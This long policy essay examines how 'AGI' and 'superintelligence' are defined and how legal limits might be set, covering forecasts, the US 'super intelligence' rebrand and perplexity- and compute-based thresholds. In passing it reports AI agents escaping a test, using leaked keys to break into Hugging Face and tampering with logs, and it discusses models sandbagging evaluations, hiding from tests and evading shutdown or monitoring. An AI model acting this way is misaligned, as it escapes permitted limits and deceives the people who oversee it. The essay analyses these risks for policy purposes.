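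Once the word AGI is set aside, the remaining factual dispute is whether a model's performance on tests predicts how well it will do real work. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical studies in which small changes to the cases made models unstable, and an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. They also played down AI's early proofs of open mathematical problems as recombinations of known techniques, but AI has produced far stronger mathematics since February. Redefining AGI doesn't make any of this evidence stronger or weaker.

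Sometimes the definition itself has consequences. Subasioglu and Subasioglu note that the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as the point when OpenAI's systems generate more than $100 billion in profit. A mediocre model could meet that standard if it sold well enough, even if a brilliant one that lost money did not. An executive who announces that a company has reached AGI might therefore be talking about test scores, the range of work its models can do, or its profits. Chalmers makes an exception for contracts because the parties can't set the wording aside when money depends on it.

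### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. In late 2025, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to restate this as a testable prediction. Amodei's description of powerful AI is long, but it left Redwood unsure whether he meant the weakest system that would count or a typical one. It was also unclear how likely Anthropic thought the prediction was, because "we expect" suggests a probability above 50%, whereas other statements used words such as "could".

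Redwood Research replaced the term with three kinds of work that such an AI should be able to do:

- all or nearly all AI research and development, at least as fast as people would do it
- nearly all of the scientific research that people can do remotely, for any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction was wrong. Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, and assumed Anthropic meant about 50%. So the exercise removed much of the vagueness, but a large disagreement about the facts remained.

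Redwood Research also wanted earlier signs of who was right. Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so Redwood Research worked backwards from March 2027 to infer what Anthropic should expect before then.

| Date | What Anthropic's prediction would imply |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as productive |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | About 5 times |
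| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

People can still disagree about these numbers. Anthropic's staff survey in April 2026 gave an average speed-up of 4, well ahead of the schedule, while Kokotajlo's estimate in August was 2, well behind it. The two figures come from different ways of estimating the same quantity, so the schedule defines what to measure but not how. Amodei's earlier prediction that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 had a similar weakness. Redwood Research thought the prediction had probably failed, but objected more to the measure, because AI can write most of the lines without making engineers much more productive.

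The deadline is still seven months away. The 6% estimate is more than a year old, and the AI Futures Project's November forecast that AI will probably automate AI research during 2027 is much closer to Anthropic's view. Because Redwood Research wrote down what would count, readers can tell that forecasters have changed their minds about the pace of AI, and haven't just loosened the criteria.

### Disagreements that survive a definition

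Experts often disagree almost as much when they all answer the same carefully worded question, which suggests that wording isn't the main cause of their disagreement. On the defined questions in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. Most of the rest was presumably each expert's own uncertainty.

Experts can also agree about measurements but disagree about what follows from them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected AI to outdo humans at every task by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally good at predicting AI's progress during 2025, which was measured mostly by defined tests, so they may differ mainly about how long better test scores take to change research and the economy. METR (2025) found enough disagreement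 about the consequences of AI that automates AI research that it ran a pilot survey on them with the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey's 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted what would happen after several hypothetical test results, so they didn't have to agree on whether AI would achieve those results.

The strongest evidence against the idea that experts disagree because of wording comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It reports an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent weeks reading, debating and writing forecasting questions. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was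 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

Participants had a definition of the catastrophe and plenty of time to clear up misunderstandings, so wording is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common such disagreements are among experts in general. It does show that these disagreements can persist through much more discussion than most public arguments about AI get.

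The choice of question still affected how far apart the groups appeared. When the Institute asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including major falls in population or well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. A sceptic who says "AI isn't an existential risk this century" and a worried expert who says "AI could go terribly wrong" may therefore disagree less than they think. But the groups did disagree on the narrower question, and the participants struggled to find evidence that would resolve it soon. One of the best tests they found that could be settled by 2030 was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, they expected the result to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

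## How politicians, companies and the public use the words

The participants in that study had weeks to ask one another what they meant, but most people come across "superintelligence" in a headline or a speech, where they can't ask. On 22 September 2026, US President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He hoped the rest of the world would do the same.

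Trump complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake and it is not fake", Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. He also argued that the name "super intelligence" "sounds much better" and is "much more accurate", according to RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). In the same speech he dismissed warnings that AI could kill everyone and promised to encourage super intelligence, "not rein it in".

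Walker objected that same day that "superintelligence" already refers to intelligence that surpasses human capabilities. It was unclear whether Trump meant to invoke that idea, and the White House did not immediately respond to a question about it.

### The written order

On the day of the speech, before there was a formal order, a State Department official emailed the bureau that runs American missions to the UN, telling staff to change every reference to artificial intelligence to "super intelligence", as Lee (2026) reported in *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'*. A week later, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and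 grants keep their old wording, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

The order defines "Super Intelligence" as what federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in pursuit of objectives that people set. An email filter that has learned to spot junk and a program that recommends films would probably both qualify. The definition doesn't compare the machine with people, so it fits neither the threshold reading nor the comparative one.

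This makes the name hard to defend as more accurate. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's main argument, that "today's frontier systems" do far more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. That might justify a grander name for the most capable models, but the order gives the same name to the email filter.

Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The deadline was 28 November, and no draft seems to be public as of early December. Kratsios could propose a level of ability that a system must reach, which would bring the official term closer in meaning to the older one, or he could keep the existing definition and change only the name.

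Wiley warns that the new term could cause problems if federal documents no longer match state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules. The day after Trump signed his order, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one that tells state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", whatever the federal government calls it.

### What agencies write now

Federal officials have mostly complied. In October the State Department extended the change to its emails, speeches, websites and official titles, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary standards for AI, has announced it is updating its communications too.

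The departments have not applied the rule consistently. Giella found a State Department page that describes an international agreement as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence in science, but half of the 12 projects it listed for one office have "AI" in their names, including AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS).

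In November, a telecommunications failure grounded every flight in the United States. When a reporter asked the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be responsible, he replied, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember." Hendrix (2026) thought Mullin almost seemed to be joking, in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* Trump takes the name "super intelligence" more seriously, and has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy.

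None of this would mislead anyone who knows that SI is the government's name for AI. Mullin's listeners knew what he meant, and a scientist applying for an energy grant can treat the two abbreviations as synonyms. The risk is greater for people who use "superintelligence" in its older sense, or who hear others use it that way.

### One word for two things

The day after Trump's speech, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described a proposal by two members of Congress to ban superintelligence, which the article treated as one type of AI. A week later, the government was using the word, spelled slightly differently, as its name for all AI. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, wants to keep the older meaning. In early December he predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a large language model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super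 intelligence".

Spelling helps somewhat to distinguish the order's term from the industry's, since the order uses two capitalised words and the industry usually writes one. But listeners can't hear the difference in a speech, and print doesn't always preserve it. On the first day, RTL Today spelled the term as one word when it quoted Trump's remark that every new technology brings challenges and "superintelligence is no exception".

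People also move between the meanings without noticing. Guy Zidkia, the head of the company mylo AI, told Giella that superintelligence surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, which is close to Bostrom's definition. He then defended the official name because it "acknowledges the direction" AI is moving in, but moving toward that definition is not the same as meeting it. Trump may be doing something similar. On 4 December he said the technology is "indeed super" but "might be too super" at times, which makes sense only if the word describes how capable a system is.

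Even if the Department of Energy's Super Intelligence software is perfectly safe, that is no evidence about the safety of a machine that outthinks everyone. Using one word for both makes it easy to argue that superintelligence can't be very dangerous because the department uses it every day and nothing terrible has happened. The confusion can also work against the government. Someone who reads that Trump will "only encourage" super intelligence may conclude that he wants to build a machine far beyond human control, though the sentence leaves open whether he does.

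A second meaning also makes the word less informative, as an extension of the earlier calculation about vague language shows. There, hearing that an AI was "superhuman", with the cutoff equally likely to be 70, 90 or 95, raised the odds that it scored 96 and not 80 from 1:4 to 3:4. Suppose that people used "super intelligence" with the same three cutoffs, but that half of all speakers now follow the executive order and apply it to any AI. An AI that scores 96 always earns the name. One that scores 80 earns it from every speaker who follows the order and from a third of the others, so the odds become

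$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = \frac{3}{8}$$

The listener now puts the chance of the higher score at 27%, compared with 43% before the change and 20% before hearing anything. If every speaker followed the order, the listener would learn nothing about the score from the word. A listener who had never heard of the order would still put the chance at 43% and overestimate the AI.

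So far there is little sign that the renaming has drowned out warnings about superintelligence in the older sense. Senator Bernie Sanders, one of the two politicians behind the proposed ban, repeated his demand for it in early December. Giella reported this in the same article as the renaming and didn't need to explain which kind of superintelligence Sanders meant. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that people could not control a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". A phrase that long is clear whatever the government calls its software. Shorter warnings, particularly slogans such as "stop superintelligence", are easier to misunderstand.

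### Who gains from the new name

Several commentators think the new name is meant to improve AI's image. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes it as part of an effort by Trump and technology executives to change the narrative. The timing is consistent with that view. Walker notes that Trump began pushing for a new name amid protests over data centres and worries about jobs, and that his advisers had warned him that distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. This evidence is circumstantial and also compatible with the reason Trump gave, since someone who thinks a name sounds fake may also think it puts voters off.

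Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc, although "superior" had won at least one earlier poll. The voters were Trump's own followers, and they couldn't choose to keep "artificial intelligence", so the poll doesn't show that the public, or even his followers, wanted a new term.

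The name "artificial intelligence" was also marketing. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, recounts how the computer scientist John McCarthy chose it for a 1955 grant proposal, largely to set the project apart from the rival field of cybernetics. Sinha thinks the words people use for AI distort their understanding of it and derail law and policy, and blames both safety campaigners and enthusiasts. Litt (2026), in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, similarly argues that the usual vocabulary stresses intelligence too much and artifice too little.

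Sinha's best example is "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements. A chatbot produces true and false sentences by the same process, but the word suggests that it normally perceives the truth and has briefly stopped. Sinha is less convincing about safety, when objecting to phrases such as "rogue agency" in reports on the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. What the agents did is alarming without any metaphor. By Sinha's own account, they got past the barriers around their test, used leaked passwords or keys to enter the company's servers, and tampered with logs.

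### What companies mean by superintelligence

AI companies used the word long before Trump did. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling superintelligence, which it described as "AI systems much smarter than us". *Introducing Superalignment*, by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, explained in a footnote that OpenAI had chosen "superintelligence" over "AGI" "to stress a much higher capability level". Because nobody knew how fast AI would advance, OpenAI preferred to prepare for the harder problem. That is a sensible reason to use the stronger word, although the announcement doesn't specify how much smarter these systems would be.

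Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, used the word differently in a July 2025 letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to bring everyone a personal version, which would help them pursue their goals, make things and become better friends. He contrasted this with a future in which a central system does all the valuable work and people live on what it produces. That contrast explains "personal", but a patient human assistant could help with everything he listed, so none of it requires an AI that outperforms people.

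Microsoft's version is "humanist superintelligence". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the company's AI work, introduced it in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* in November 2025 as very advanced AI that will "always work for, in service of, people and humanity more generally". Suleyman wants systems that concentrate on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, and have limited autonomy. He says this is safer because a system with a narrow job should be easier to contain than one that can do anything. However, the definition includes the good behaviour that safety researchers are trying to achieve. An AI that turned on its users would not be a humanist superintelligence, so the term is reassuring only if Microsoft can tell in advance whether a system it has built meets the definition.

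The table compares these descriptions with the official American one and with Wang's warning, which was not meant as a definition.

| Who uses the word | At which tasks? | Better than whom? | By how much? | How reliably? | Under what conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government, 2026 | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | No comparison | Not stated | Not stated | People set the objectives |
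| OpenAI, 2023 | Not stated | "Us" | "Much smarter" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, 2025 | Whatever the user wants help with | No comparison | Not stated | Not stated | One person directs it |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Particular problems, such as diagnosis | No comparison | Not stated | Not stated | Limited autonomy, in the service of people |
| Wang, 2026 | Every field | "Humans" | 1,000 times | Not stated | Not stated |

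Only OpenAI and Wang compare the AI with people, and both were writing about danger. Meta and Microsoft left the comparison out when describing products they hope to build. Nobody has a scale of intelligence that could be used to check Wang's precise-looking figure.

Critics suspect that companies benefit from this looseness. Amanda Caswell, in Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* (2026), cites a CNBC report that Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had begun to replace "AI" with "superintelligence" on calls with investors. Caswell wants evidence before accepting the new term. An investor who hears it may picture the machine Bostrom described, which would be worth almost any price, while the company has promised only a good assistant. If the company delivers only the assistant, it would be hard to show that its promise was false.

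That shows how a company could exploit the word, but not that any company intends to. The word can also hurt a business. Opponents of advanced AI use it for the thing they most want to ban, so a company that claims to be building superintelligence invites them to take the claim literally. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI also warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, which is unlikely to reassure customers. The charge of exploitation is strongest when a company uses the word for a product already on sale, because the company could report test results comparing the product with people but has chosen a label instead.

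### What the public takes from the words

The best evidence that labels matter comes from experiments that predate the renaming. In a 2022 paper subtitled *Does Terminology Affect Human Perceptions and Evaluations of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems?*, Markus Langer and colleagues described automated decision systems to members of the public and varied only the term each person read, such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" or "computer program". In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, the label changed how complex people thought the systems were and how much they trusted them.

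Langer and colleagues didn't test "superhuman" or "super intelligence", so the size of the effect for those words is still a guess. It wouldn't be expensive to find out. Researchers could give 2,000 people the same description of a chatbot, call it "AI" for half of them and "super intelligence" for the other half, and ask whether it could outperform a doctor. If about half of each group would otherwise say yes, the standard error of the difference is

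$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

so a gap of about 4.5 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. A third group could read "better than the median doctor at diagnosis", which would show whether a plain description prevents the misunderstanding.

Opinion polls that use these words can't separate attitudes to the technology from reactions to the label. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5% supported fast development without regulation. Wording alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap, which is good evidence that Americans want caution. But the 64% combines people who would accept superhuman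 AI under some conditions with people who never would, and it doesn't show whether respondents were picturing a better chatbot or a machine that could overpower governments.

Misunderstanding the word could have practical consequences well before anyone builds a superintelligence. A 2026 paper on AI in emergencies treats the belief that AI is superhuman as a misconception behind people's reliance on machine translation. Suppose an official who speaks only English uses a chatbot to translate a flood warning into Vietnamese. The chatbot is far better at Vietnamese than the official, who can't tell whether "move to the upper floor" has become "move to the lower floor". The family reading the warning needs the chatbot to be as good as a professional translator, who would probably have caught such a mistake.

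Correcting the belief would only partly solve the problem. An official who knows that the chatbot makes mistakes may still use it during a flood at night if no translator is answering the phone.

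## Whether a legal limit on superhuman AI needs a threshold

A loose warning about superhuman AI can still make people careful, but a law has to be clear enough for a company to tell what it may not build and for a court to decide whether the company built it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law so vague that ordinary people have to guess what it forbids.

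Some laws work without a numerical threshold. Most countries have an offence of dangerous driving as well as speed limits, and courts can apply it because they have seen thousands of cases and mostly agree about the clear ones. Nobody has seen a superintelligence yet, so a court would have no earlier cases to go by.

### What the proposals would ban

The best-known proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), is a petition organised by the Future of Life Institute. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This description specifies the tasks and, roughly, who the AI is compared with, but it gives no margin more exact than "significantly". "All humans" could also mean each person separately or everyone working together.

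News agencies described the target in their own words. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) described it as AI "capable of outsmarting humans", which arguably includes a chess program. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described it as AI "vastly more capable than humans". The difference hardly matters for a petition, which Prince Harry and Steve Bannon could both sign because any of these versions covers the machine they fear. If enacted as laws, however, the three versions would ban different things.

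The conditions for lifting the ban are vague too. The petition requires "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in", and people already disagree about how to count the public. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The 95% seems to include everyone in the institute's poll except the 5% who backed unregulated development, so people who weren't sure would count as opponents.

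In Cappelletti's paraphrase, the Sanders–Casar bill counts a system as a superintelligence if it either exceeds human cognitive ability or could "plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". The first criterion has the usual gaps, since it doesn't specify the tasks, the people used for comparison or the margin. The second avoids these gaps by specifying a danger. An AI no better than a good engineer, hacker and general might meet the second criterion if someone could run a million copies of it.

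An older bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, uses a different kind of limit. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, and it would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI. According to the bill summary on CongressDocket, a system is "advanced" if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" separately. MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent superintelligence, welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) because developers would have to disclose information about their systems. Neither bill seems to have become law.

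| Proposal | What sets the limit | Would it cover an AI that only matches people? |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, superintelligence | Long-term autonomy and "superhuman cognitive performance", among other things, in CongressDocket's summary | Not on the summary's wording |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, advanced AI | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training | Yes, if its training was that large |
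| Sanders–Casar, superintelligence | Exceeds human cognitive ability, or could destroy or disempower humanity, in Cappelletti's paraphrase | Only if it could destroy or disempower humanity |

The Sanders–Casar bill would probably restrict many human-level systems too, because besides banning superintelligence, it would pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. The pause would apply much sooner than the ban, which matters to anyone who supports only the ban.

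Definitions based on performance can also only be applied too late for a ban on *development*, because nobody can test whether an AI outperforms all humans until someone has built it. A company could break the law and learn this only from the test results. To prevent that, officials need something they can measure before or during training.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed several "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Their earlier essay with Ilya Sutskever, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, used a single bar. It called for strict oversight of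 only the most powerful systems and warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar".

Altman and Brockman didn't say where any of the thresholds should be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they also didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because Altman and Brockman did say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

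The words "relative to people" could cause more trouble than the missing number. Altman and Brockman would let the limits loosen as human abilities grow, and better AI makes people more capable. Suppose each new AI may be at most twice as capable as people, on some agreed scale, and "people" includes people using the previous AI. If they are at least as capable as the AI they use, the limit can double with every generation. The tenth AI could then be over 1,000 times as capable as unaided people without breaking the rule. Comparing AI with people as they were at a fixed date would prevent this. The DeepMind researchers made this kind of comparison when they set their bar for superintelligence at experts with 2010 technology.

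### Perplexity

Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which they called their "closest approximation of model IQ". It measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, then for a passage of *N* tokens

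$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{log-perplexity}}$$

Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08)/3, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

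A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The post argued that AI progress is mostly progress in predicting, or equivalently compressing, large amounts of text, and it published scores for OpenAI's models. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of them. The last column gives the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure.

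| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI. One milestone could be a successor to the programs that now check a model's written reasoning.

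A limit set at a log-perplexity near 0.70 might soon matter. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take more than two and a half years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

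The faster rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problems and applied two years of research all at once. If that is right, part of the drop came from a backlog of research. Some of it could also be a quirk of the data, since the test used a small amount of text from OpenAI's own code. But a regulator who had assumed the old rate would have expected to have years to write the rules, and it would be rash to count on having that long now.

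### No human level

Perplexity is an odd choice for a limit on how far AI may exceed people, because people are bad at predicting tokens. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared how well people and language models predict the next token in a text. They measured how often the first guess was right in one experiment and perplexity in another. In both, people did worse than even fairly small models, such as the weakest version of GPT-3.

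So on this measure AI has been superhuman for years, even when models could barely hold a conversation. No point on the scale corresponds to a typical adult, a professional or a team, and nobody could tell from a limit of 0.70 alone how far ahead of them an AI was at persuasion or hacking. Someone would have to test models with different scores to find out, and the results might not apply to the next model. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki admits to not knowing what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

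A limit can still be useful without a human level to base it on. An engineer who doesn't know exactly when a bridge will fail can set a weight limit a little above what has already crossed it safely, then inspect the bridge before raising the limit. A perplexity limit could work the same way, as a point at which to stop and examine the AI before going further, but it shouldn't be described as a measure of how superhuman the AI is.

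### Anthropic's reply

Four days after Altman and Brockman's post, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called the measure "an excellent research tool" but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

A perplexity limit misses a large part of training because perplexity measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as writing code and earns rewards for doing them well. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples, which use an overall capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same perplexity but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a better perplexity than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A perplexity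 limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Mowshowitz had noticed the same problem before Kaplan replied. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, he pointed out that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure, despite coming almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training, so a limit set just past GPT-4's score would hardly have slowed it.

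Kaplan's second drawback is that the measure is easy to game. Testers usually look for cheating that makes a model seem better, but under a limit, a company would want its model to seem worse. It could, for example, flatten the model's predictions so that the correct token typically gets a probability of 40% instead of 50%, while keeping the tokens in the same order of likelihood. Log-perplexity would rise from 0.69 to 0.92, about the level of GPT-4, and the model would be just as useful. An auditor could probably undo a trick that crude. Small changes to the training would be harder to spot, and Kaplan thinks they would have almost no downside for the company.

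A limit could also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also reports from the same reply that labs could use their time below a limit to find better training methods. Progress might then be very fast once the limit was lifted.

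Scores from different companies aren't comparable yet either. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers the perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each model's negative log-probabilities add up to 100. If the first splits the passage into 125 tokens and the second into 160, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.625, so only the second has crossed a limit of 0.70. This is the easiest problem to fix, because regulators could give every company the same passage and divide the total by its number of characters.

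Kaplan's first objection seems decisive against a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki never proposed such a limit. Kaplan would keep perplexity as one measure among several, alongside a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These added measures are closer to what people are worried about, but they can also be gamed, since a company or a model can do badly on an ability test on purpose. They can mostly be measured only once a model is far along, whereas a company can check perplexity throughout pretraining and stop at the limit.

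### Limits on computing power

A law can avoid both "superhuman" and perplexity by limiting how much computation goes into training. Officials can estimate this before training starts. A common rule of thumb is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{number of parameters} \times \text{number of training tokens}$$

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would need about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Nobody has to find any radiologists or superforecasters to compare it with, and a company can't easily hide a building full of chips.

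The rule does not measure ability directly. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in early December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, often far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. So a threshold that senators chose in 2025 to identify advanced AI would miss most of a leading company's releases in 2026.

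Lowering the threshold would help for a while. If researchers learned each year to get the same result with a third of the computation, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take fewer than 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years. A threshold lowered to match would cover more and more companies, many of them building harmless things. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill allows the Energy Secretary to write a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it, and that could take longer than training the next model.

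The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses computation more flexibly. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but the developer can contest this, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. The Act therefore treats the number as a reason to look closely at a model and leaves the final decision to people who can consider what the model does. This gives them a lot of discretion, which would be hard to accept in a law that sends offenders to prison.

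### Limits on particular abilities

A law could instead forbid an AI that can do a specific dangerous thing, such as breaking into a power company's computers without human help. This is close to Yudkowsky's advice to name the ability behind each danger. Such a law would cover an AI that is only as good as a professional hacker, which most definitions of superintelligence would not, and it would allow a program that is superhuman at chess.

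The second part of the Sanders–Casar definition takes this approach, but the ability it names is disempowering humanity, and nobody can safely test that by letting an AI try. Officials would have to choose smaller tests, such as whether the AI can copy itself to another computer or hide what it is doing, and decide how many passes are too many. The bill would therefore leave officials to set the actual threshold.

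An AI that breaks into the practice network has the ability to do so, but even in a good test, failure is harder to interpret. The AI may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it badly, or the AI may have recognised the test and held back. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being evaluated as they improve. A list of forbidden abilities also can't include a danger nobody has thought of, which is the best argument for keeping a general limit alongside it.

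Some abilities are also hard to measure. A rule might require a pause once AI made a company's engineers three times as productive, but Anthropic's staff survey and Kokotajlo's estimate would fall on opposite sides of that threshold. A legislature that set such a limit would have to specify the method of measurement as precisely as the number.

### Principles before definitions

On the day OpenAI published its proposal, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants such principles to come before a British AI law.

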